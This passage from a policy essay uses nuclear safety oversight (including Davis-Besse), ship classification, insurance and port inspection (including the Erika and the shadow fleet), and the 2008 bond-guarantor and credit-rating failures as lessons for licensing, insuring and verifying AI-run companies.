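
American plants have become safer on the usual measures. The oil-spill commission reported that by 2011 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year than in the 1980s, and that the rate of collective radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth. It credited INPO only "in part" for these improvements.

It couldn't have said much more, because too many things changed at once. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules, the operators created INPO, and insurance requirements grew. All the plants came under the new system, so there were no similar plants outside it to compare them with. The NRC itself has attributed some of the improvement to more than 25 years of operating experience.

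From the late 1990s, electricity reforms also led utilities to sell about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned money only when the plants ran. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, and found that safety improved after the sales. Her study is a better test than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it tests the effect of the profit motive. No comparable study isolates the effect of INPO's grades, NEIL's premiums or the shared liability.

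### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it was not designed to take the pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

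The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the NRC's resident inspectors had seen signs of it. The leak rate from the cooling system rose in 1998. After a repair it was still at least twice its old level, but it stayed under the legal limit of one gallon a minute. Workers, who had seldom needed to clean the air coolers, had to remove boric acid from them 28 times in about two and a half years. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged repeatedly, and some contained rust.

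A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them. He told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant, because he didn't know what rust and boric acid together might mean. Nobody told specialists elsewhere in the NRC about the deposits, though they might have known.

The regulator had outside evidence that it didn't understand, and it also trusted the company. The NRC rated the operator, FirstEnergy, as a "good performer" throughout the years of corrosion, and so inspected the plant less. From 2000, all of its colour-coded assessments of Davis-Besse were green, the best rating. Those assessments combined inspection results with figures that FirstEnergy reported about itself.

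Some of FirstEnergy's records were wrong. A work order from 2000 recorded the cleaning of the lid as "performed without deviations", but videotapes described in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) show that deposits remained near the centre, where nobody could inspect the steel underneath. Both resident inspectors had assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor.

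An earlier mistake affected many plants at once. In 1993, groups of reactor owners told the NRC that workers would notice this kind of leak long before it did serious damage. The NRC agreed without checking several of the assumptions behind it, including that plants carried out their corrosion checks properly.

The last chance to act came in the autumn of 2001, after inspectors had found dangerous cracks at a similar plant. The NRC asked operators to examine their reactor lids by the end of December, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but let the plant run until mid-February. It relied on a risk estimate that GAO's consultants later found too low, and even that estimate was above the level the agency normally accepts. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled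 the NRC in these discussions, and agreed to pay $28 million.

Less is known about the other layers. If INPO was already visiting every two years, its teams went to Davis-Besse at least once while the acid was corroding the lid, and they didn't stop it. Its grades are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it had marked the plant down. In a confidential report written after the discovery and leaked to the *New York Times*, INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

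INPO's inspectors start with data from the plant, so the false cleaning record could have misled them as it misled the NRC. NEIL sets its premiums partly by INPO's grades, so any resulting mistake in those grades could have been passed on to the insurer. But INPO and the insurers also inspect plants themselves, and only the NRC is known to have relied on FirstEnergy's inaccurate reports.

GAO recommended that the NRC look for early signs that an operator's attitude to safety was getting worse. The NRC replied that this would come too close to managing the plants, and that it had to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information. It did require closer inspections of parts prone to cracking, and it reports that many operators later installed lids made with more resistant alloys.

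### What the insurance claim brought out

NEIL's most useful contribution came years later, after FirstEnergy had claimed $200 million from it for the damage and the two sides went to arbitration. In December 2006 FirstEnergy submitted consultants' reports suggesting that the incident had been a fluke. FirstEnergy's own investigators had reached a different conclusion in 2002, and so had the NRC (Toledo Blade, 2007).

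NEIL saw that the new account, if true, meant its other members' plants might also be at risk. The consultants wrote that cracks could grow much faster than engineers had assumed, and the NRC's rules on monitoring leaks depended partly on the old assumption. In February 2007 NEIL raised this with FirstEnergy in a letter, explaining that a mutual company has to consider all its members.

When the NRC learned of the letter, it asked for the consultants' report, and in May it sent FirstEnergy a formal *Demand for Information* (2007). In its reply, FirstEnergy took full responsibility and accepted that it could have found the damage by 2000 if it had followed its own programme for detecting leaks and corrosion. It dropped the insurance claim that December, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio FirstEnergy Drops $200 Million Insurance Claim for Acid Leak* (2007).

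FirstEnergy had an interest in telling its insurer that nobody could have foreseen the damage, and in telling its regulator that it understood its failures and had corrected them. The contradiction came out only because the regulator saw what the company had told its insurer. A licensing office for AI-run companies could ask for copies of their insurance claims at very little cost.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy a record $5.45 million. The two-year shutdown of Davis-Besse cost the company about $640 million, mostly for repairs and replacement electricity. The most it could then have owed for that reactor after a disaster at another company's plant was less than a sixth of that amount. The prospect of losing a reactor is probably a stronger reason for care than any of the penalties, but it did not ensure enough care at Davis-Besse.

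### Few plants and known owners

INPO can gather the chief executives of all the nuclear operators in one room, which would be impossible with 5,000 AI-run companies. Each reactor pays about 1% of the losses above the first policy, but each of 5,000 companies would pay only 0.02%, so they would have little reason to watch one another. Pools of perhaps 50 similar companies would restore the incentive, though a small pool has less money to cover losses. Peer ratings also depend on a poor grade embarrassing somebody. A human owner might dislike explaining a grade of 4 to other owners, but nobody knows whether an AI manager would change its behaviour.

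Reactors also change slowly. Many have run since the 1970s on designs that inspectors know well, so a thorough visit every two years is worthwhile. An AI-run company can replace its model overnight, and earlier inspections may then be of little use. The nuclear industry may also start to change faster. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) hopes for a surge of new reactor licences and recommends abolishing mandatory hearings.

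Some of the new reactors would be exempt from the shared liability, because reactors below 100 megawatts owe no later payments. Their owners therefore don't have this reason to watch other plants. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that it would need at most $74 million of liability insurance. The federal government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

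Collecting money after an accident works only if the companies still exist and can pay. A reactor can't move to another country, and the NRC knows who owns each one. It also requires evidence that operators could make the later payments, such as a surety bond, a letter of credit or accounts that show enough cash flow. An AI-run shop with $60,000 could promise to pay $50,000 after somebody else's accident, but its agent might have spent the money by then, or its owner might have closed the shop. A pool of such companies would have to collect most of the money in advance.

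### The argument over the liability cap

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, since each reactor would count separately for the later payments. Congress or the victims would have to cover the remaining $42 billion or more.

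Supporters reply that the Act guarantees victims a source of money, probably pays them faster than ordinary lawsuits would, and has so far cost taxpayers little. The industry still says it couldn't build new reactors without the cap. The better argument is that a single operator couldn't pay all the damages from a very large accident, whereas the pool also draws on every other operator, so victims might collect less without the cap.

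Congress could remove the cap and keep the pool, though, so that operators still shared the payments but the one that caused the accident also paid whatever else it could afford.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990). Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and arrived at about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. Much of the disagreement is over how likely a disaster is, since none has happened in the United States on the scale in question. Allen's proposed federal backstop would require a similar cap for AI companies, and whoever set it would have to guess the chance of an AI disaster from far fewer years of experience.

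## Merchant ships: flag state, classification society, insurer and port

Shipping is a closer comparison for AI-run companies than nuclear power is, because a merchant ship can change its name, owner and nationality within months.

Many shipowners put each ship in a separate company. Suppose an owner has ten ships worth $20 million each, and one sinks and does $100 million of damage. If one company owned them all, victims could claim against the nine remaining ships, worth $180 million. But if each ship has its own company, the company that owes the money has lost its only asset. An owner who ran ten AI-managed shops through ten companies could limit claims in the same way.

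The owner also chooses the country where the ship is registered, called the flag state, which sets many of the rules on board. Countries such as Panama and Liberia register ships for a fee, even when the owners have no other connection with them, much as Delaware does with companies.

### Who examines the ship

| Layer | What it provides or decides | What it examines itself |
|---|---|---|
| Flag state | Registration and safety certificates | Often little, because it can delegate surveys |
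| Classification society | A certificate for the hull and machinery | The ship, at set intervals |
| P&I club | Insurance for harm to others | Claims records, and some ships, mostly older ones |
| Port state | Whether a visiting ship may leave | Certificates and general condition, and more if something looks wrong |

A classification society is a private organisation that writes technical standards for ships and sends surveyors to check that ships meet them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society.

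A protection and indemnity (P&I) club is a mutual insurer that shipowners own together. It pays claims for losses such as crew injuries, damaged cargo and oil pollution. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) dates the first club to 1855, after a new British law exposed shipowners to claims that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion.

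### One survey behind several certificates

Under an international treaty, the Civil Liability Convention (CLC), a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs a certificate showing that its owner is insured against oil pollution. Getting one usually takes four steps:

1. A classification society surveys the tanker. Many flag states also let the society issue safety certificates on their behalf.
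2. A P&I club insures the tanker, normally on condition that the owner keeps its classification and safety certificates valid.
3. The club sends the flag state a statement of cover, which people in the trade call a blue card.
4. The flag state issues the CLC certificate because it has the blue card. The captain can then show the certificate to port inspectors and to charterers, the companies that hire ships.

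The flag state relies on the insurer for financial assurance, and the insurer relies partly on the flag state's safety certificates. The classification society's surveyor has examined the ship itself, which keeps this reliance from being circular but also means that the arrangement can be no more reliable than the survey.

Suppose a survey misses a dangerous fault on a tanker 10% of the time. If the flag state, the insurer and the charterer each send their own surveyor, and the surveyors' mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the fault one time in 1,000. If they all rely on the same survey, the tanker still has three approvals, but all three will miss the fault one time in ten.

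### The Erika

The *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker built in 1975, left Dunkirk for Livorno in December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. On 11 December its hull began to fail in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay. It sank the next day, about 30 nautical miles from Brittany, and its oil reached several hundred kilometres of coast.

French investigators had to work out who was responsible for the ship. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, Giuseppe Savarese owned it through a Maltese company, Tevere Shipping. A company in the Bahamas handled the ship's commercial business, and Panship handled maintenance, crew and certificates. The oil company Total had chartered the ship.

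The Italian classification society RINA had surveyed the *Erika*. According to the charges set out in the appeal judgment, *Clemente et a. c/ Conseil Général de la Vendée et a* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2010), RINA had also certified the safety management of Panship, the ship's manager, so both ratings came from the same organisation.

RINA was the last of four classification societies to class the tanker Erika, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*, which describes how easily owners could "class-hop", or switch societies. RINA took over in 1998, when a shipyard in Montenegro repaired the hull. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor found corrosion during an annual survey in Sicily, but RINA left a closer examination until January, and the ship sank within a month of the survey.

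RINA's own inquiry blamed a small structural failure or leak low in the hull, followed by cracking, as Marine Link's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom* (2000) reported. According to ITIC, an insurer of maritime service firms, experts appointed by the French courts concluded instead that severe corrosion in the ballast tanks had made the loss inevitable, and that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in its 1999 surveys.

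Total could have provided independent evidence of the *Erika*'s condition, because it had its own system for vetting the ships it hired. On appeal, it blamed the owners and RINA, which had certified the tanker as sound. But the courts found that proper vetting would have shown that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms, that its class certificate had not been renewed beyond a two-month period, and that it showed signs of more serious faults.

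In 2008 the trial court convicted RINA, Total, Savarese and Panship's director of causing pollution. It fined them between €75,000 and €375,000 each and awarded victims €192 million in damages. The CLC directs claims to the shipowner and protects charterers unless they were reckless. The appeal court held that Total had been negligent but not reckless, so it did not have to pay the damages. In September 2012 France's highest court upheld all four convictions and ruled that Total had been reckless, which made it liable for damages again.

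RINA had also claimed immunity, arguing that it had acted for Malta, a sovereign state. The French courts rejected the claim, partly because RINA had taken part in the proceedings for years before raising it. In another case involving RINA, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that this immunity doesn't cover a classification society that isn't exercising public powers. A state that licenses AI verifiers could avoid this dispute by stating in the licence that they can be sued.

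The evidence about the *Erika*'s hull was faulty, but its insurance certificate was accurate and victims received money. The insurer's liability was limited to about €13 million. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which collect money from companies that receive oil by sea, raised the total available to about €185 million.

### What changed after the Erika

The European Union passed several laws in response. They required port inspectors to examine older tankers more thoroughly and ban ships that had been detained repeatedly, and they phased out single-hull tankers over several years. When a ship changes classification society, the old society must pass on its records, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has completed any overdue surveys and repairs. If a court makes a government pay for an accident that a society's negligence caused, the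 government can recover money from the society. Since 2009, the societies that the EU recognises have also had to fund an independent body that checks their quality systems.

Large tanker spills fell from an average of about eight a year in the 1990s to three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, according to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation. The decline had started decades before the *Erika* sank, so the reforms can't be the only cause.

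The owner still chooses and pays the surveyor, and the classification society's risk of liability depends on the court. When the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, Spain sued the American society that had classed it. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 2012 because Spain hadn't shown that the society was reckless. A French court had earlier ordered the Italian society RINA to pay for negligence alone.

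### Port inspections

A port can hold a foreign ship until the owner repairs it. Ports in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. Its *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 60% of them, detained ships in 688 cases (4.18%) and banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019, and the organisation found no single area of non-compliance that explained the rise.

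Inspectors visit risky ships more often, so these figures don't show what share of all ships is unsafe. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every five or six months and a low-risk one every two to three years. The risk rating depends partly on the records of the ship's flag state and classification society, so an owner who picks a lenient flag or society can expect more inspections and delays.

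This gives flag states that compete for ships a reason to keep standards up. From 2023 to 2025, ports detained the ship in 32% of inspections of Cameroon-flagged ships, compared with 4% for Liberia and 3% for Malta. Liberia, Malta and Panama are all on the Paris MoU's white list of well-performing flags. Letting owners choose their jurisdiction need not lead to lax standards if the places where they do business enforce those standards through inspections. A state could likewise inspect AI-run companies more often if they come from jurisdictions with poor records.

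The best evidence that inspections prevent accidents comes from Sabine Knapp, Govert Bijwaard and Christiaan Heij's *Estimated Incident Cost Savings in Shipping due to Inspections* (2011). They analysed half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 and estimated how much an inspection reduced a ship's risk of total loss. An inspection by American or Australian port authorities saved about $70,000 to $190,000 on average, far more than it cost. Inspections by industry vetting schemes saved even more, especially for tankers. Ships weren't selected for inspection at random, so some of the effect may come from differences between ships that the data didn't capture.

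The Tokyo MoU, which coordinates ports in Asia and the Pacific, claims that falling casualty rates and their strong correlation with detention rates prove its inspections work, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. This is weaker evidence, because both rates would also fall if owners bought better ships.

Inspections can also find problems on ships with valid certificates. Marine Link's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that in a 2025 campaign on ballast-water equipment, most ships had the right documents, but inspectors often found that the equipment didn't work properly or that the crew didn't know how to use it. Ships that never call at a participating port escape these checks.

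### The shadow fleet

Many of the tankers that avoid these ports belong to the "shadow fleet", which carries oil from countries under sanctions. Its ships are often old, with hidden owners and no insurance from the main P&I clubs. The fleet grew quickly after Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in December 2022. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* cites an estimate that the fleet had 1,140 oil tankers in August 2025, more than 18% of the world's tanker fleet.

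Some ships fly the flag of a country that never registered them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 such ships by November 2026, up from 529 in April, according to *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026). Not all belong to the shadow fleet. Criminals set up websites that imitate national registries and sell forged documents, sometimes for countries that have no international ship registry at all.

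Insurance documents can be worthless too. Ro Marine, a company that claimed to have an office in Oslo, issued certificates of cover to 255 ships, 76 of them linked to the shadow fleet, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026). It had sent clients a forged approval letter from Norway's financial regulator, with the wrong seal and a fake signature, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud* (2025). The company had never occupied the office, and TradeWinds reports that there was no evidence it had assets to pay a claim. The regulator ordered it to stop, and Norwegian authorities charged four people.

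The trade site Infomarine traces the discovery to September 2024, when an insurer in Ghana asked the Norwegian regulator about Ro Marine. If that is right, one enquiry exposed a company whose certificates covered hundreds of ships.

The tanker *Caroline Bezengi* shows what can happen when several layers are missing. In June 2026 its crew reported an explosion off Oman and abandoned the ship about three days later. The ship then ran onto rocks with a nearly full cargo of Russian crude. It was reporting a Cameroonian flag, although Cameroon had removed it from the register that month, according to The Maritime Executive's *Oman Faces Environmental Catastrophe off Dhofar Coast From Grounded Tanker* (2026). Salvors normally need the owner's permission, but the listed owner, a one-ship company in Shanghai, didn't answer. Legal difficulties delayed the salvage.

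Oil later reached the mainland. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that by September no insurer had come forward to pay for the clean-up, which could cost $200 million to $500 million.

Governments have started to check documents at sea. Nordic and Baltic countries ask passing tankers for proof of insurance and share the names of those that refuse or send fake papers. In December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality. Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality.

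Owners have responded by registering with Russia. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026) reports that 107 shadow-fleet tankers switched between January 2025 and June 2026. Their registration is genuine, so they can no longer be boarded as stateless ships, but Russia has an interest in keeping them at sea. Checking that a licence is real doesn't help much if the authority that issued it doesn't want to enforce its rules.

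### Poor evidence and forged documents

RINA had issued the *Erika*'s certificates, so a call to RINA would have confirmed that they were genuine. Somebody had to enter the ballast tanks and measure the steel to discover that the hull was unsafe, which takes time and skill and may make the owner miss a voyage.

A port official could have exposed Ro Marine's certificates as false without any engineering knowledge, by asking the Norwegian regulator whether it had licensed the company. Such checks take little effort, but each official may assume that somebody else has already made them. The remedy is a public list of approved insurers and registries, and a duty to consult it.

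AI-run companies could suffer from both problems. A digital signature can prove that a certain verifier issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it, but not that the verifier is licensed or tested the agent well. Ro Marine could have put valid digital signatures on its own certificates. A bank or customer dealing with an AI-run company would have to check the verifier's licence as well as the signature, and somebody would still have to repeat some of the tests.

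### Mutual risk pools for AI agents

Afroze proposes adapting the P&I clubs to AI agents. She would start with three pools, for financial services, health care and human resources. Companies that supply or use AI systems would have to join once they passed a certain size, for example 10,000 employment decisions a year. Those with better safety practices would contribute less.

Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving who was at fault. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence caused the harm. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

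Paying victims first is an advantage because they may be unable to tell whether the model or the company using it was at fault. Compulsory membership also stops careful companies from dropping out and leaving the careless ones in the pool. But a threshold of 10,000 decisions would exempt a small shop like Andon Market. Small companies are the most likely to be judgment-proof, so recovering money from them afterwards would often be impossible.

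Afroze also suggests suspending the cover of members that fall short. In shipping, a tanker without insurance can lose its CLC certificate and so its access to most ports. An AI-run company that lost its cover could keep trading unless a licensing office or its bank stopped it, and anyone it then harmed could not claim from the pool. The pool therefore needs to be backed by a licence, or something like it, for suspension to be safe.

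Sharing losses between pools works less well for AI than for ships, because AI losses are more likely to hit every pool at once. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model causes one $400 million claim in each of the three pools. Each pool pays the first $50 million of its own claim, and together they share the remaining $1.05 billion. If they split it equally, each pays another $350 million, for a total of $400 million, the same as it would have paid without sharing. The reinsurers pay nothing, because no claim exceeds $500 million. The pools would need reinsurance that treats all losses from the same flaw as one event.

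Afroze argues that a mutual avoids moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured, because every member pays when one has a large loss. But sharing losses also gives each member less reason to care about its own safety, as with the reactor operators' shared payments. In a pool of 50 equal members, a careless company would pay only 2% of the losses it causes, unless the pool raised that company's contribution or recovered the money from it.

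Members could reduce this problem by inspecting one another, as American reactor operators do through INPO. The pool would have to organise and fund the inspections, as INPO does, because a single member would rarely save enough by inspecting another to cover the cost. Afroze doesn't propose such inspections. In her design, as in the P&I clubs, elected members set the rules and professional managers assess the risks.

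Inspections between rivals would be awkward, because a bank that examined a competitor's lending agent could learn commercial secrets or exaggerate a fault to get the competitor's insurance suspended. AI-run companies may also have no staff to lend as inspectors. They could send agents to read one another's logs, but an agent running on the same model as the one it inspects may miss the same faults.

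Afroze's pools would include both suppliers and users of AI systems, so a hospital could test a supplier's diagnostic model, and the supplier could check whether the hospital was using it as intended. The two wouldn't be direct rivals, and each would know things the pool's managers might not. The hospital might still hesitate to report a supplier it couldn't easily replace, so the pool's own staff would need to repeat some of the tests.

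## Financial guarantors and credit ratings in the 2008 crisis

All of the *Erika*'s certificates depended on one survey, but a surveyor had gone aboard the ship. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers, rating agencies and regulators approved hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage debt largely by trusting one another's judgements.

Issuers borrow money by selling debt securities, which promise the buyer interest and the return of the sum lent. An issuer may be a town that needs a sewer or a bank that has bundled thousands of home loans. Rating agencies grade how likely the issuer is to pay. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the best, through BBB, the lowest "investment grade" level, down to D for default. Since the 1970s, issuers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate them, much as AI companies in California will usually choose and pay their verifiers.

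A financial guarantor, such as MBIA or Ambac, is an insurer that promises to make the payments on a debt security if the issuer doesn't. The issuer pays the premium, and the security takes the guarantor's rating if that is higher than its own. The European Central Bank's *"Monoline" Financial Guarantors* (2008) reports that guarantors had insured about $2.4 trillion of debt by the end of 2006. Towns, states and other public bodies owed $1.4 trillion of this, and more than $800 billion was in securities backed by loans.

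Regulators made high ratings valuable. American rules have treated highly rated debt more favourably than other debt since 1931, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Under a 2001 rule, a bank holding $100 million of mortgage securities needed about $1.6 million of capital if they were rated AAA, $8 million if BBB and $16 million if BB. Other rules barred money market funds and some pension funds from buying low-rated securities. A guarantee that lifted $100 million of securities from BBB to AAA therefore freed about $6.4 million of a bank's capital and made the securities available to buyers who couldn't otherwise have bought them.

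### How the guarantors and the agencies relied on each other

1. An agency rated securities backed by pools of mortgages, using data about the loans.
2. Banks bundled slices of those securities into new ones, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). When Moody's rated a CDO, it took each slice's chance of default from the rating the slice already had.
3. Guarantors insured the safest-looking slices of many CDOs, which the agencies had rated AAA.
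4. The agencies rated the guarantors AAA, partly because the guarantors insured only highly rated securities.
5. Other debt that the guarantors insured, including the debt of thousands of towns, took their AAA rating.
6. Capital rules accepted that rating, so banks held little capital against the debt.

In December 2007, five months after the first mass downgrade of mortgage securities, S&P tested whether Ambac and MBIA could survive the losses. It confirmed both at AAA, citing the quality of the CDOs they had chosen to insure, but warned that the ratings might change. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, S&P judged that quality by the CDOs' own AAA and "super AAA" ratings. The guarantors had used ratings to choose what to insure, and S&P treated their choices as evidence of good judgement.

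This reliance wasn't fully circular, because the agencies also rated the CDOs without the guarantee. S&P therefore relied on the guarantors and on earlier ratings, including its own, but neither gave it new information about the mortgages.

The damage was much greater where ratings depended on other ratings. Just under 10% of the 2006 mortgage securities that Moody's rated Aaa, its equivalent of AAA, eventually failed to make a promised payment of principal, compared with more than 80% of the Aaa slices of CDOs from the same year. Part of the gap arose because many CDOs held the riskier slices of the mortgage securities, but errors in the ratings of those securities also carried over into the CDO ratings.

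The guarantors had little money to absorb such errors. By its own count, Ambac had guaranteed $524 billion of debt at the end of 2007 and had about $14.5 billion to pay claims, including premiums it had yet to collect, or less than three cents per dollar guaranteed. ACA, a smaller guarantor, had about $425 million of capital to back about $69 billion of guarantees.

Three cents was more than enough for towns' debt. At a hearing of the House Committee on Financial Services (*Municipal Bond Turmoil*, 2008), its chair, Barney Frank, cited Moody's figures showing no defaults between 1970 and 2000 among 14,775 public issuers whose taxing power backed their debt. He said that requiring those issuers to buy insurance was "like asking a vampire to buy life insurance". Rating agencies graded public bodies more harshly than companies, which made the insurance look more useful than it was. Spencer Bachus,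 the committee's senior Republican, answered that investors know nothing about a small water board and might not lend to it without a guarantee.

The safe business gave the guarantors steady premiums and an AAA rating, and they used both to move into CDOs. Before regulators allow an insurer of simple AI agents to cover riskier ones, they should ask whether its good record comes from insuring similar risks.

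### The downgrades

| Date | What the agencies did |
|---|---|
| July 2007 | S&P and Moody's downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities |
| December 2007 | S&P cut ACA from A to CCC and confirmed Ambac and MBIA at AAA |
| January 2008 | Fitch cut Ambac from AAA to AA |
| June 2008 | S&P cut Ambac and MBIA to AA; Moody's cut Ambac to Aa3 and MBIA to A2 |
| November 2008 | Moody's cut both to Baa1, three steps above junk |

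Investors had lost confidence long before June 2008. *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit* reports the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. A week before S&P's downgrade, insuring $10 million of Ambac's obligations for five years already cost about $957,000 a year. Investors would not have paid that much to insure a borrower they believed was AAA. S&P could have looked up the price, although market prices can overshoot in a panic.

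The downgrades spread in several directions. Contracts tied to MBIA's rating obliged it to make $2.9 billion of early repayments and set aside $4.5 billion of collateral after Moody's June cut. Banks that had bought protection from the guarantors had to record losses on it, and owners of insured securities needed more capital or had to sell, according to the European Central Bank. When Moody's cut Ambac to Baa1, HousingWire reported, the securities it had guaranteed fell to Baa1 too. (Securities with better ratings of their own could keep those.)

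Many towns had borrowed through auction-rate securities, whose interest rates were reset at regular auctions. The market was worth $330 billion in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Auction-Rate Securities*. Investors had kept buying partly because they trusted the guarantors. By 14 February 2008, 87% of the auctions were failing. Bachus told a House Committee on Financial Services hearing that day, *The State of the Bond Insurance Industry* (2008), that the rate on sewer debt in Jefferson County, Alabama, had risen from 3% to 10% that month. The sewer system had not become three times as risky in that time, although the county had other problems, including corruption in its financing deals, and went bankrupt in 2011.

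### Ratings that make themselves true

A credit rating can affect the risk it measures, because a company with a worse rating usually pays more interest, which makes default more likely.

*Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models a company whose interest rate rises when an agency lowers its rating. The owners keep making debt payments as long as the business is worth more to them than those payments, so higher interest makes them default sooner. The agency wants its ratings to be accurate, so it gives each grade to companies with a certain chance of default. The correct rating depends on when the owners will default, and their decision depends on the rating, so more than one outcome can be stable.

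A simpler version shows why. A company owes $100 million and defaults if next year's earnings don't cover the interest. Earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere between $4 million and $54 million. An agency gives a "good" rating if the chance of default is 5% or less, and a "poor" one otherwise. Lenders charge 5% interest after a good rating and 12% after a poor one.

| Possible earnings | Rating | Interest due | Chance of default | Is the rating correct? |
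|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m to $54m | Good | $5m | 2% | Yes |
| $4m to $54m | Poor | $12m | 16% | Yes |
| $2m to $52m | Good | $5m | 6% | No |
| $2m to $52m | Poor | $12m | 20% | Yes |

In the first two rows the company is the same and both ratings are correct. The interest rates are also reasonable, because if lenders recover 62 cents on the dollar after a default, they can expect to earn about 4% in either case. Nobody could tell from the default rate alone which rating the company deserved.

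The last two rows show what happens if earnings prospects drop by $2 million. At the old interest rate, the chance of default would rise only from 2% to 6%. But 6% is too high for a good rating, so the agency downgrades the company, its interest more than doubles and the chance of default reaches 20%. In Manso's model, too, a small shock can lead to a downgrade of several grades or to immediate default, even though the agency is accurate.

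Manso concludes that agencies should consider how a rating affects the company's survival as well as whether it is accurate. When two ratings would both be correct, the more lenient one produces fewer defaults. He finds that more competition between agencies can lead to lower ratings and more defaults. Other economists expect the opposite. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes how an issuer can approach several agencies and hire the most generous, which pushes ratings up. The two findings are compatible because Manso assumes that agencies try to be accurate, whereas an agency competing for fees may not.

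*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* tests whether downgrades themselves change companies' behaviour. Agencies have usually refused to rate a company above its government, so when they downgrade a government, they also downgrade the country's strongest companies, whose businesses may be no worse than before. Those companies cut investment and borrowing more than similar companies whose ratings were already below the government's. A downgrade can evidently do harm even when it doesn't reflect any change in the company's business.

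Guarantors are especially exposed to this feedback because their AAA rating is the product they sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008) explains that a guarantor that loses this rating can write hardly any new business and must pay claims from the money it already has. In January 2008 Ambac planned to raise $1 billion to protect its rating. Moody's put Ambac on review for a downgrade anyway, Ambac's shares fell 39% in a day, and an analyst quoted in *Clock ticking for troubled monolines* doubted that it could still raise the money. Ambac dropped the plan and Fitch downgraded the company, so the threat of a downgrade had helped to cause one.

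Ambac did raise $1.5 billion in March, which kept its AAA from S&P and Moody's for three more months. This fits Manso's model, but the guarantors weren't sound companies ruined by a loss of confidence. An AAA rating could lower a guarantor's costs and bring it customers, but it couldn't prevent homeowners from defaulting on their mortgages. Moody's eventually estimated that FGIC, another large guarantor, would lose more on the debt it insured than it had available to pay, according to *Moody's: FGIC unable to meet payments*. Ambac's parent company went bankrupt in 2010.

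Inflated credit ratings may have helped borrowers avoid default for a while. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission suggests that these ratings enabled more subprime lending, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit. Easier loans probably pushed up house prices, and while prices rose, a borrower in trouble could sell or refinance. The low default rates of those years then seemed to justify the ratings. An AI verifier's good record could mislead in the same way if certified companies stayed in business because customers trusted the certificate.

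### Why the ratings were wrong

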